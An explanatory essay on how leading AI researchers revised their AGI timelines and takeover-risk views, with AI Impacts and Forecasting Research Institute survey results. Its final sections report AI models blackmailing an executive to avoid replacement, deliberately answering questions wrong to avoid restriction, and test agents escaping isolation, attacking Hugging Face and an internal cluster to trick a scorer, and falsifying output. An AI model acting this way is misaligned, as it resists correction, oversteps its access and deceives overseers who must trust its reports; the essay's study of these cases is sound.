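Accounts of his timeline differ slightly. Analytics India Magazine says he went from 30–50 years to 5–20, while Futurism quotes him as telling CBS that he had expected general-purpose AI in "20 to 50 years" and now thought it might take 20 or less. In an April 2025 interview, he gave 4 to 19 years for superintelligence, or 2029 to 2044. That is a year later than the 2028 to 2043 implied by an estimate of 5 to 20 years made in 2023, although PPC Land called the new estimate a significant acceleration and he said in the same interview that AI had developed "even faster than I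 thought".

He changed his mind because of a comparison between two ways of storing knowledge, which he set out in a Cambridge lecture that May. A neural network's knowledge is in its weights, the strengths of its connections. A company can train thousands of identical copies of a network at once, each on different text. Each copy works out how its weights should change, the computers average those changes, and every copy applies the average, so all of them learn from all the text.

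Brains can't share what they learn by copying changes in their connections, because no two brains are wired alike. A teacher instead has to produce words and actions for the pupil to imitate. Hinton calls knowledge of this kind mortal because it dies with its hardware. In his abstract for the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023), he concludes that digital computation is probably far better than biology at acquiring knowledge and "may soon be much more intelligent than us". According to Fortune (2023), he told the BBC that digital systems share knowledge as if 10,000 people each automatically knew whatever any one of them learned.

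Speech carries about 39 bits a second, while a fast link carries 100 gigabits a second. Sending a 16-bit change for each weight of a trillion-weight network would take 160 seconds over the link and about 13,000 years at the speed of speech. This exaggerates the gap in useful knowledge, since a short sentence can teach a lot to a listener who already knows the subject.

The lack of continuous learning that Kelly points to also weakens Hinton's argument. Copies of a model share what they learn during training, but companies usually freeze the weights before release.

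Hinton was also impressed that language models know about a thousand times as much as a person while having far fewer connections. By Chollet's definition, that isn't evidence of intelligence, because the models needed vastly more text than anyone could read. The two men could draw opposite conclusions from the same chatbot because they used different measures. Hinton was counting how much a network learns per connection, where digital models were ahead of people, while Chollet counts how much it learns per unit of experience, where they were far behind.

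Hinton revised both his timeline and his view of the danger because both depended on how well he thought digital networks learn compared with brains. If brains learn better, machines will approach human ability slowly and from below, but if digital networks do, there is no reason to expect them to stop at the human level. His argument doesn't require machines to redesign themselves to go well beyond that level, so Chollet's case against an intelligence explosion doesn't rebut it.

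It doesn't show that such machines would turn on people. Hinton told Brown's audience that people have built-in motives, such as finding food, and AI does not, a point Chollet also accepts. But Hinton expected someone to let the systems set their own subgoals, and gaining control is useful for almost any goal. The systems would also have learned manipulation from every novel ever written and from Machiavelli, so they could get people to pull levers the systems couldn't reach.

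Hinton's recent statements are more urgent. On 6 October 2026 he said that if models keep improving quickly and start to help build their successors, there may be only one or two years left to prepare regulation and safety tests (Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026)). This was a deadline for governments, not a forecast of when superintelligence would arrive. He wanted developers to prove that a model is safe before releasing it, as drug companies must, but he didn't think AI could or should be stopped. By November he called it "foolish to keep developing these things" until people understand how to live with them (Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'*). He told Kennedy (2026), in *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming*, that there was "a significant chance" of AI exterminating humanity.

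Hinton says he gives probabilities to show that a risk is serious. Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a 'Corrupt, Senile Felon'* quotes his comparison to a bus with a 10% chance of crashing, which nobody would board. His dates deserve some caution. Jensen Huang has attacked his predictions, and Constantin (2026), in *'We're creating alien beings'*, reports Hinton's reply and his support for a call by 400 scientists for a global body to contain AI. At least one of his predictions was badly wrong. In 2016 he said people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten, but hospitals still need radiologists.

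### Bengio and the time to prepare

Bengio had known the argument for takeover risk for years. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, an August 2023 blog post, he recalls reading a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* and following its reasoning about machines whose aims differ from ours. He thought the problem deserved attention but would matter only in the distant future.

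He gives three reasons why he hadn't worried, all of which assumed that human-level AI was "decades to centuries away". The systems in his laboratory were too incompetent to feel like a threat, he expected society to enjoy large benefits long before the danger arrived, and he thought the eventual machines would probably be so unlike existing ones that nobody could design safety measures for them yet. Chollet gave Carroll a reason much like the third in 2024.

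When ChatGPT appeared, Bengio first looked for its mistakes and found some. Time describes his reaction as "visceral" and says he took all winter and much of the spring to adjust. GPT-4 then reasoned better than its predecessor, apparently without a basic change in design. Bengio had also spent more than two years on his own method that might let neural networks reason deliberately, so he had grounds to think the remaining gap could close. He revised his estimate for AGI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence.

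That removed all three reasons at once. He adopted Hinton's point about digital copies, and he noticed how easily a programmer could turn a chatbot into an agent that acts on the internet. He concluded from further reading about AI safety that nobody knew how to make such an agent controllable. In his case, the earlier date increased the danger because it left perhaps five years, rather than a century, to solve that problem.

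One part of his reasoning looks weaker now, because the ARC results suggest that more computing power and data alone were not enough and companies had to add reasoning methods. But they did so within two years, which fits his range well.

Bengio thinks researchers find it painful to suspect that their life's work could be destructive, so they look for reassuring arguments. That could explain why some of his colleagues aren't worried, but researchers who have become worried can be biased too, and Bengio says he probably is. He writes in his *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* that he "would really like to be convinced that we need not worry".

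In his later research, Bengio has tried to get the benefits of powerful AI without building agents. He presented his proposed system, Scientist AI, in his April 2025 TED talk *The Catastrophic Risks of AI*. One part would generate theories that might explain the available data. A second would use those theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. The system would have no goals in the world and would take no actions.

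Scientist AI could still restrain systems that do act. Suppose an agent proposes running a program on a hospital's servers, and the hospital allows at most a 0.1% chance of serious harm. If Scientist AI estimates the chance at 3%, the hospital's software blocks the program. LeCun's planner makes a similar check inside a single machine, but it also proposes and scores its own actions. Bengio keeps only the predictor because he doesn't trust anyone to get the rest right.

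The predictor can still be wrong, as it can in LeCun's design. Anyone who has one can also turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best serve a goal, and how easily this can be done alarmed Bengio in 2023. Scientist AI therefore needs trustworthy owners or strict rules about its use. It also has to compete with agents that do the work themselves, which most customers will prefer.

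### Hofstadter and a theory of mind that failed

Hofstadter won a Pulitzer Prize for *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), in which he tried to explain how a self could arise from lifeless parts. His answer was a loop in which a system represents and refers to itself. He never thought machines were incapable of this in principle. But in June 2023, he told Amy Jo Kim in the podcast episode *Doug Hofstadter* that he had expected to wait "hundreds of years" for anything even remotely like a human mind. He had also expected machines to approach our level but never pass it.

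He formed this expectation while programming in the 1960s, when a single typing error ruined a program. He saw artificial intelligence as the art of making very rigid things behave fluidly. Then machines beat the best players at chess and go, learned to translate, and began to answer hard questions in ordinary language.

He was most disturbed that language models met his own test for meaning. As a young man he had written a program that strung words together at random to make grammatical sentences, and he decided that its words meant nothing because they didn't track anything in the world. ChatGPT's words mostly do, despite some absurd mistakes. So he felt obliged to say that they have meaning and ideas behind them, and that there is some thinking and perhaps some degree of consciousness. He called this a slippery slope and said that nobody knows how far down it we are.

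He was also amazed that deep thinking could come from a network whose signals travel in only one direction, with no loop. But a language model adds each word it produces to its input and rereads the whole text before choosing the next. This is a narrow kind of loop, so his theory may be less damaged than he feared.

His new date was hardly a forecast, since he was torn between five years, twenty years, and having no idea. The failure of his theory also led him to see AI as dangerous. He had assumed humanity's place was secure because he believed the human mind was too intricate for anyone to match soon. Without that belief, he thought people would soon be as far below machines as cockroaches are below people.

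Hofstadter's fear was different from Hinton's. He called the destruction of humanity "conceivable" and said it wasn't clear that it would happen. He was more certain that AI would eclipse humans, which he found terrifying even if nobody died, though he thought a handover that took hundreds of years might be acceptable. He had voiced some of this fear in 2014, when he told a room of Google engineers that AI terrified him because human creativity might turn out to be easy to imitate. After seeing the language models of 2023, he expected that to happen.

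### Five reactions compared

| Person | Evidence accepted | Premise dropped | Premise kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, 2023 | Language models know far more than a person, with fewer connections | Brains learn better than digital networks | Neural networks can be truly intelligent |
| Bengio, 2023 | ChatGPT's command of language, GPT-4's reasoning | Human-level AI is too far off to prepare for | Machines with the wrong aims could escape control |
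| Hofstadter, 2023 | Fluent text whose words track the world | The mind is too complex to match for centuries | Minds arise from physical hardware |
| Chollet, 2025 | Models that adapt to a new problem | The leading models can't adapt | Intelligence is a tool, and self-improvement meets bottlenecks |
| LeCun, to 2026 | Language models do well at mathematics and software | None clearly | Human-level AI needs another design, whose goals engineers can set |

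The first three accepted fluent language as evidence in 2023. Chollet waited two more years for evidence of adaptation, and the ARC scores suggest he was right about what the 2023 models lacked. But his current estimate of about 2030 is near the early end of the 2028 to 2043 range that Hinton and Bengio gave in 2023.

Bengio and Chollet are the most useful pair to compare because both had considered the argument for takeover risk before they shortened their AGI timelines. Bengio thought the argument was sound but the danger remote, so a shorter timeline removed his only objection. Chollet had rejected the argument in 2017 for reasons that mostly weren't about timelines, and he still held those reasons when he shortened his own.

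### LeCun's answer to Hinton and Bengio

LeCun thinks his two fellow prizewinners were too impressed by language. In October 2023 he told the *Financial Times* that debating existential risk was very premature until someone had a design that could rival even a cat at learning. Though a cat can't write an essay, it understands its surroundings well enough to plan a jump onto a shelf it has never seen. People tend to judge intelligence by conversation, and a machine trained on human conversation is bound to do well by that standard. This is a good reason to doubt that GPT-4 was close to human intelligence, but a weaker reply to Hinton and Bengio, whose forecast ranges didn't begin until 2028 and who were asking how long it would take to prepare.

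LeCun has since called an AI takeover science fiction. Bengio had already answered that in his 2023 post, pointing out that nuclear power and spaceflight were once science fiction too. He retells a 1939 disagreement between the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard over a nuclear chain reaction, which Fermi thought had a 10% chance of being possible. Fermi thought the cautious response was to play this down, while Szilard thought it was to assume a chain reaction would happen and take precautions. Bengio thinks Fermi's caution is right for a scientist making claims, and Szilard's for someone making decisions. LeCun could agree and still object that precautions have downsides, because he expects restrictions on open models to do serious harm.

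LeCun and Hinton have come closer on what a safe machine would look like. In Toronto, Hinton compared human supervision of superintelligence to a five-year-old supervising "an extremely tough adult" (Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*). A baby does manage something similar with its mother, and in August 2025 Hinton had suggested giving AI something like maternal instincts. LeCun replied that this was a simplified version of the machine he had been proposing for years, which would have hard-wired objectives and guardrails. He named submission to humans and empathy as the two most important.

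LeCun's guardrails, however, are for the kind of machine he hopes to build. Hinton is worried about the machines companies are already building, which learn to behave mainly from training that rewards answers people like. He says this doesn't ensure they pursue the goals people intended. LeCun can fairly say the difference hardly matters if language models never reach human level, but if they do, the first human-level machines won't have his guardrails.

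## What surveys show about dates and danger

Hinton and Bengio grew more worried about AI takeover as they shortened their AGI timelines, while Chollet shortened his timeline without becoming more worried. A handful of researchers can't show which pattern is more common, but several research groups have surveyed hundreds or thousands of people about both timelines and risk.

### Four rounds of one survey

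The longest record comes from AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads. Since 2016 it has surveyed authors from leading AI conferences four times, with nearly identical questions. Grace's team asks about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and combines the answers to estimate the year by which HLMI has a 50% chance of existing. It also asks how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which would include takeover.

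| Survey held | Answers analysed | Response rate | Even chance of HLMI | Median risk of extinction or similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | Not asked in this form |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 (2059 in some accounts) | 5% |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 5% |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 10% |

ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the 2022 and 2023 survey rounds. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that researchers' forecast for HLMI moved thirteen years earlier between those rounds, and that they expected 21 of 32 nearer milestones sooner than before. Their median estimate of the risk stayed at 5%. Like Chollet two years later, the profession as a whole seems to have shortened its timelines without changing its view of the danger.

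The fourth round, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the date had moved to 2042 and that the median risk had doubled to 10%. The doubling exaggerates the change, because people tend to answer such questions with round numbers like 1%, 5% or 10%, and a few changed answers can move the median from 5% to 10%. The share of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance was between 38% and 51% in 2023, depending on the wording, and 51% in 2024. The mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%.

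The fourth-round answers are also old. Respondents gave them in the month OpenAI announced o3's scores on the first ARC test, eight months before Chollet said he had shortened his timeline.

### How much the wording matters

Grace's team also asks researchers when machines will be able to do every occupation. Their answer was 2116 in 2023 and 2098 in 2024, compared with 2047 and 2042 for HLMI. The two dates should be close, because a machine that does every task better and more cheaply than people ought to be able to do every job, and the team can't fully explain the gap. Researchers moved their date for occupations 48 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, but few of them will live to see 2116.

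Dates from different surveys are even harder to compare. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) gives a median date of 2040–2050 for the 2012 and 2013 surveys that Bostrom used in *Superintelligence*. The 2016 AI Impacts figure is 11 to 21 years later, but researchers surely hadn't become more pessimistic about progress while deep learning was taking off. The earlier surveys had asked different people about a lower standard, a machine that could do most human jobs.

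The team randomly assigns respondents one of three versions of the question about extinction. In 2023 the median answer was 5% for the general version and for a version limited to the next hundred years, but 10% for a version about people failing to control advanced AI. These answers are inconsistent, because failing to control AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more probable than extinction from AI overall. Naming a mechanism probably made the outcome easier to imagine.

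Grace's team asked every respondent to assume that HLMI will exist and divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports a median of 5% for the worst outcome and a mean of 9%. These risks are conditional on HLMI arriving, so someone who comes to expect it sooner needn't change their answer. The median was also 5% in 2016, when researchers' forecast date for HLMI was fourteen years later than in 2023.

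Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes his complaint that many of them took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Like some others, he also disliked having to assume HLMI. His complaint is fair when the aim is to measure overall worry, because a question that mentions extinction makes people consider it. But researchers can't measure how risky people think HLMI would be without asking them to assume it exists.

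### Who answers

Nine in ten people AI Impacts invited in 2024 didn't reply, and those who did may be unusually worried. Grace defends the method in *FAQ*, where she writes that the 2023 invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress" and that about 95% of those who began the survey finished it. She also found that people who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had a median risk estimate of 5%, the same as everyone else.

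That is good evidence that campaigners didn't produce the result, but it can also make the 5% figure look less meaningful. If people who have hardly thought about the subject give the same answer as people who have studied it, 5% may be what many people say when something seems unlikely but they don't feel able to rule it out.

Other biases point in different directions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of AI researchers may contain too many people who are optimistic about what the field can do. On the other hand, staff at the leading AI companies publish less than they used to, so fewer of them are invited. Grace found that people whose first degree was from Asia were less likely than average to reply, and that those who did reply expected HLMI earlier and gave higher estimates of the risk.

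Survey results can depend heavily on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard gave a median answer of around 50% to a version of the AI Impacts question before the discussion began. The question had changed slightly and two years had passed since the AI Impacts survey, but the median was probably higher mainly because the event attracted people who were already worried.

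A team at University College London instead asked more than 4,000 AI researchers to name their own concerns. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that most are not, and only about 3% named existential risk as their main worry. The response rate was 4%. A researcher can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about harms that are already happening. In the fourth AI Impacts round, 83% of respondents were substantially or extremely concerned about AI spreading false information, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals. Most researchers therefore share Chollet's fear of manipulation.

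The skeptics' near-certainty that AI won't take over is a minority view, though not a rare one. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania points out that a quarter of the researchers in the fourth round put the risk of extinction or disempowerment at 1% or less, while another quarter put it at 25% or more. He concludes that the field can't agree on anything. Few researchers hold the median estimate of 10% as their considered opinion.

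### Eleven skeptics and eleven worried people

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, organized a small debate on AI risk. According to its *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, it recruited 22 people in April and May 2023 because they disagreed strongly. The skeptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists. The concerned group were specialists recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by other people in effective altruism. For eight weeks both groups read, made forecasts, and argued online and on video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31. The institute published the full results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

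The median skeptic gave powerful AI, defined as AI that can cheaply outperform people on more than 95% of economically relevant tasks, a 90% chance of arriving by 2100. The median concerned participant gave it 88%. Their median estimates of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 were 0.12% for skeptics and 20% for concerned participants. If such a catastrophe requires powerful AI, dividing each figure by the chance of arrival gives conditional risks of about 0.13% and 23%. These still differ by a factor of roughly 170, so doubt about whether powerful AI will arrive this century does not explain the gap.

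Timing may still explain some of the disagreement about risk, since two people who expect powerful AI by 2100 can differ by decades about the year. The groups also disagreed about how long AI would then take to far exceed people in every relevant way. When the institute asked about the next thousand years, the skeptics gave a 30% chance of a severe outcome and the concerned group 40%. Severe outcomes included huge falls in population or well-being as well as extinction. Many of the skeptics therefore thought AI could well go badly wrong eventually, but not this century.

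The skeptics began with a risk estimate of 0.10% and the concerned group with 25%, and eight weeks of argument barely narrowed the gap. Many participants said that something other than the discussion had changed their estimates. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so the disagreement wasn't simply a misunderstanding.

The institute then asked which discoveries before 2030 would bring the groups closer to agreement. For each question, participants estimated how likely each answer was and what they would believe about the risk after hearing it. One of the most useful questions for this was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown without help. The institute estimated that the answer would close only about 5% of the gap, or one percentage point out of twenty. The concerned group mostly wanted to know how alignment research would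 go, while the skeptics chose questions about lethal technologies and about AI systems visibly seeking power. Theoretical arguments had little effect on the skeptics, who said that real demonstrations would shift their views.

The institute chose people because they disagreed, so the size of the gap doesn't show how common either view is. But intelligent people can evidently expect powerful AI this century, spend two working weeks on the arguments for takeover, and still think a takeover very unlikely.

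### Tools and agents

Severin Field's 2025 survey, *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, suggests that unfamiliarity with AI safety concepts explains some of the disagreement. Field surveyed 111 AI experts, whose opinions formed two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool, much as Chollet does, and the other saw it as an agent that people might not be able to control. Although 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea behind Russell's coffee robot. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with such concepts.

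Field recommends explaining the concepts better. But low concern could equally be the cause of unfamiliarity with them, because someone who thinks of AI as a tool has little reason to read about machines that resist being switched off. The institute's skeptics learned the arguments and kept their estimates, and LeCun knew them well enough to debate instrumental convergence with Russell in public. Ignorance may explain why many ordinary researchers are calm, but it doesn't explain the prominent skeptics well.

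### What the 2026 panel expects if AI comes quickly

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel surveys AI scientists, people in industry, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) found that nearly all of the panel's forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI companies predicted. About half of the variation in the forecasts came from disagreement between people, and the rest from each person's own uncertainty.

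In spring 2026 the panel was asked about AGI, defined by the institute as AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree it existed before 2100. Assuming that happens, the median year was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026). Both dates are later than the 2042 given for HLMI in the fourth AI Impacts round, even though HLMI includes physical work and the panel answered more than a year later. The two surveys reached different people, and the panellists were predicting the panel's future verdict, which is a different kind of question. The institute had previously got this distinction wrong when describing a similar question, and corrected its account after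 readers pointed out the error, as the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP* records.

In May and June the panel gave the most direct evidence so far on whether dates and danger move together, because the same people estimated the risk at two speeds of progress. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks by then. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the people alive within five years:

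| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These experts estimated that a catastrophe this century would be about five times as likely if AGI arrived earlier. Optimists and pessimists gave the same reason as Bengio, that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would come first and push governments to act before a catastrophe.

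The figures may also explain why the AI Impacts median did not change in 2023. Suppose someone accepts both estimates for 2100, treats the two scenarios as the only possibilities, and raises the chance of rapid progress from 20% to 50%. Their estimate of the overall risk rises from 3.6% to 6%. Even after such a large change in timeline, a person who answers in round numbers might well say 5% both times.

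The panel's definition of catastrophe differs from a takeover. It excludes a loss of control in which few people die and includes a war in which people use viruses that AI helped design.

Experts and superforecasters agree much more when the threshold for harm is lower. Superforecasters, who made up most of the skeptics in the 2023 experiment, gave a median 70% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050. The median expert on the panel gave 62%, and the public gave 35%. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that, without new precautions, 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10% chance of catastrophic results by 2030. "Catastrophic" there could mean a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion, so a severe enough cyberattack would qualify.

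Only one small poll covers the weeks after GPT-6 Astra's release. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that the news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers online in early October. About 22% thought AGI already existed, and another 44% expected it within five years. About 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving system would be a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% found it somewhat plausible. About half expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. With so few respondents, the percentages could easily be off by ten points even if the sample was representative, and nobody knows whether it was.

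### What the averages leave out

Agreement among researchers doesn't prove them right about dates or danger. A group that moved its HLMI forecast thirteen years earlier after fourteen months of news had evidently misjudged its own subject. It has had far less chance to correct its judgement of extinction risk, which nobody can check against experience. Grace claims only that the answers are rough estimates and that they refute the once common belief that nobody who works on AI is worried about it. Both claims are sound, but they are little help in judging whether the worried researchers or the calm ones are right.

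A median risk estimate can stay the same even when individual opinions change. For example, five hypothetical researchers might all move their AGI dates ten years closer while their risk estimates go from 1%, 2%, 5%, 20% and 40% to 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 30% and 60%, respectively. The median is 5% both times, although two researchers have become less worried and two more worried. The mean rises from about 14% to 19%, which is one reason to look at both.

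Comparing rounds of the AI Impacts survey can't show how individual researchers' views changed, because each round invites people who published in a different year, and the 2023 round drew on three times as many venues. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is better suited to this because it is meant to survey the same people for three years. If the panelists who bring their AGI dates forward most also raise their estimates of catastrophe most, Hinton and Bengio are typical. Chollet is much less of an exception if the two changes are unrelated.

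## Whether experiments and incidents with language models count as evidence

The skeptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 debate said that real demonstrations of AI seeking power would shift their views more than theory had. Researchers have staged several since then, and in 2026 AI agents broke into other organisations' computers without being told to. Almost all of these systems were language models. Someone who considers language models a detour on the way to AGI can therefore reply that this misbehaviour is poor evidence about future human-level AI.

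### What the discount is worth

The force of this reply depends on how sure someone is that AGI won't grow out of language models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person puts the conditional risk of takeover at 5%. A bad incident would triple the odds if AGI turns out to resemble today's language models, and change nothing if it doesn't. Tripling odds of 5 to 95 gives 15 to 95, or 13.6%. If the person gives language models a 10% chance of being the route to AGI, the new estimate is

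0.1 × 13.6% + 0.9 × 5% = 5.9%

With an 80% chance, it would be 11.9%. The same incident is almost irrelevant to one person and more than doubles the other's estimate.

LeCun expects human-level AI to need a different design, so he can discount evidence from language models almost entirely. Chollet can't, because he brought his date forward after systems built on language models began to adapt to new problems. If those systems are evidence about when AGI will arrive, they are probably also some evidence about how it will behave. He could answer that their ability to adapt will carry over to the next design and their other features won't, but he would have to explain why.

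### Blackmail and covert actions

Anthropic published the best-known experiment in June 2025. Its researchers had sixteen models from several companies act as an email assistant at an invented firm, usually with a goal such as promoting American industry. The emails revealed that an executive was about to replace the assistant with a model that had a different goal, and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict between goals, blackmail almost disappeared. In one comparison, explicit instructions against such behaviour cut the rate from 96% to 37%.

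In another version, the researchers had Claude Opus 4 consider whether the situation was real before it acted. It resorted to blackmail in 55% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in about 7% of those where it wrote that it was a test. If the model had been playing along with obvious fiction, it should have blackmailed more often when it wrote that the situation was a test. The result also suggests that a model that recognises a test will look safer in it than it would elsewhere.

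In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported on tests that counted covert actions, in which a model withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. In one test, documents suggested that OpenAI would not release a model that did too well at chemistry. OpenAI's o3 wrote in its reasoning that it should get some questions wrong, and it then answered some incorrectly.

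Across 26 kinds of test, o3 took covert actions 13% of the time, and o4-mini, a smaller model, did so 8.7% of the time. After OpenAI trained both models to read a short set of rules against scheming and reason about them before acting, the rates fell to 0.4% and 0.3%.

Optimists can reasonably cite a thirtyfold drop from a fairly simple form of training. But the trained models also wrote more often that they were probably being tested, and the researchers found that such reasoning lowers the rate by itself. Nobody knows how much of the drop would remain in ordinary use.

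### The chimpanzee comparison

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the British government's AI Security Institute, compares such studies to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan, and researchers were thrilled. Then Herbert Terrace of Columbia University documented every exchange between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers, and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim with the right signs without realising it. One of Nim's "sentences" was sixteen signs long and only asked for an orange.

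Summerfield and colleagues think research on scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of goals people didn't intend, has some of the same faults. Much of it relies on anecdotes. People often cite a story in which GPT-4 deceived a worker on the odd-jobs website TaskRabbit into solving a puzzle designed to keep out bots, but seldom mention that a researcher suggested the website and did the browsing.

Other studies lack a proper comparison. In a study of deliberate underperformance, researchers told models to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and the models complied, as a model that follows instructions would. In a study of cheating at chess, o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games, and the group accepts that result. But the study also counted unexpected moves as hacks, and some of those may have been bad moves.

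These skeptics object to the blackmail study because its scenario closed off other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under heavy pressure. They compare a language model to an actor, who can play a gangster convincingly without being violent offstage. They also suggest testing conflicting instructions with a harmless story, such as telling a model to recommend one dessert and also telling it that another is better. If the model wavered between the two, they argue, nobody would consider it a threat to humanity.

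The skeptics are right that Anthropic's blackmail study doesn't measure how often models misbehave. A 96% rate in a scenario built to invite blackmail is very little evidence of how often office assistants will blackmail anyone, and Anthropic said it had seen no case in real use. The other objections are weaker. The experiment did include a condition without the pressure, and conflicting instructions would be more likely to make a model waver than to produce nearly the same behavior every time. The comparison with an actor holds only if the model's actions have no real effects, and an agent connected to a real mailbox sends real emails whatever role it is playing.

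Summerfield and colleagues want better methods for studying AI scheming because they think the danger should be taken seriously. They don't claim that scheming is impossible or even unlikely in future.

### Hugging Face and the other break-ins

A year later, evidence also came from events that researchers had not scripted. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software vulnerabilities, with fewer safeguards than its public products have. About 1,200 agents, each of which OpenAI had meant to isolate, began sharing notes, and around 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

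OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Agents also gained administrator control of a research cluster inside OpenAI. The company's security alarm went off on 19 July, eight days after the agents first ran code at Hugging Face. The incident did not affect OpenAI's customer data.

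The cause was largely persistence. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Tasks from that group made up 93% of those in the agents' shared notes, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to appear there as a solved one.

Most agents had already found a way to cheat and get the right answer. But some had read how the test's designers scored it, and the agents reasoned that the scorer would reject an answer without a genuine solution behind it. They attacked Hugging Face mostly to find out how the scorer worked so they could trick it. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check for a genuine solution, so the attack gained them nothing.

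OpenAI had reason to present itself well, but outsiders also examined the evidence. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises. In a summary for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, Greenblatt (2026) says the agents tried hard to make their cheating look legitimate to the scorer. More than 7% of the transcripts contained falsified output, though the falsifications the investigators saw were trials that were easy to notice. The agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

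This investigation was narrow. OpenAI supplied about 1,300 transcripts, nearly all from a single week, and the agreed scope excluded its safeguards and its response. The investigators took no payment from OpenAI.

OpenAI's case was the most serious of several. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during security tests. In August Meta confirmed that one of its models had broken into another company's systems and changed them. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that OpenAI's agents worked their way around restrictions, whereas Anthropic, Meta and Google traced their incidents to tests that someone had wrongly left connected to the internet.

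OpenAI then found more cases, and has told over 100 organisations that its models may have bypassed their security or otherwise affected their websites. On 28 September Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within the scope people had authorised in internal tests.

### Did the agents do as people asked?

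LeCun finds none of this alarming. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, he said that the agents "are doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that their sandboxes, which are closed computing environments for running untrusted programs, were "leaky and horribly designed". He called the incidents totally preventable and said that many AI laboratories lack a basic grasp of cybersecurity.

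Others who share this view say the word "rogue" is misleading. Fortune (2026) quotes the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who thinks such language makes the problem of control even harder. People who imagine that the agents acted of their own accord may forget who built them. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been fairly cautious.

Social Europe's *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work* gives the fullest version of the argument. It defines agency as the capacity to originate one's own goals, and argues that the agents originated none, since everything they did, including breaking out, served a task that people had set. Its author had earlier proposed testing for agency by asking whether a system can refuse a task because of its own values. Some agents refused to join the attack, and one wrote that it was "clearly unethical". But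 they were refusing other agents, and they may well have been following OpenAI's training, so their refusals don't settle much.

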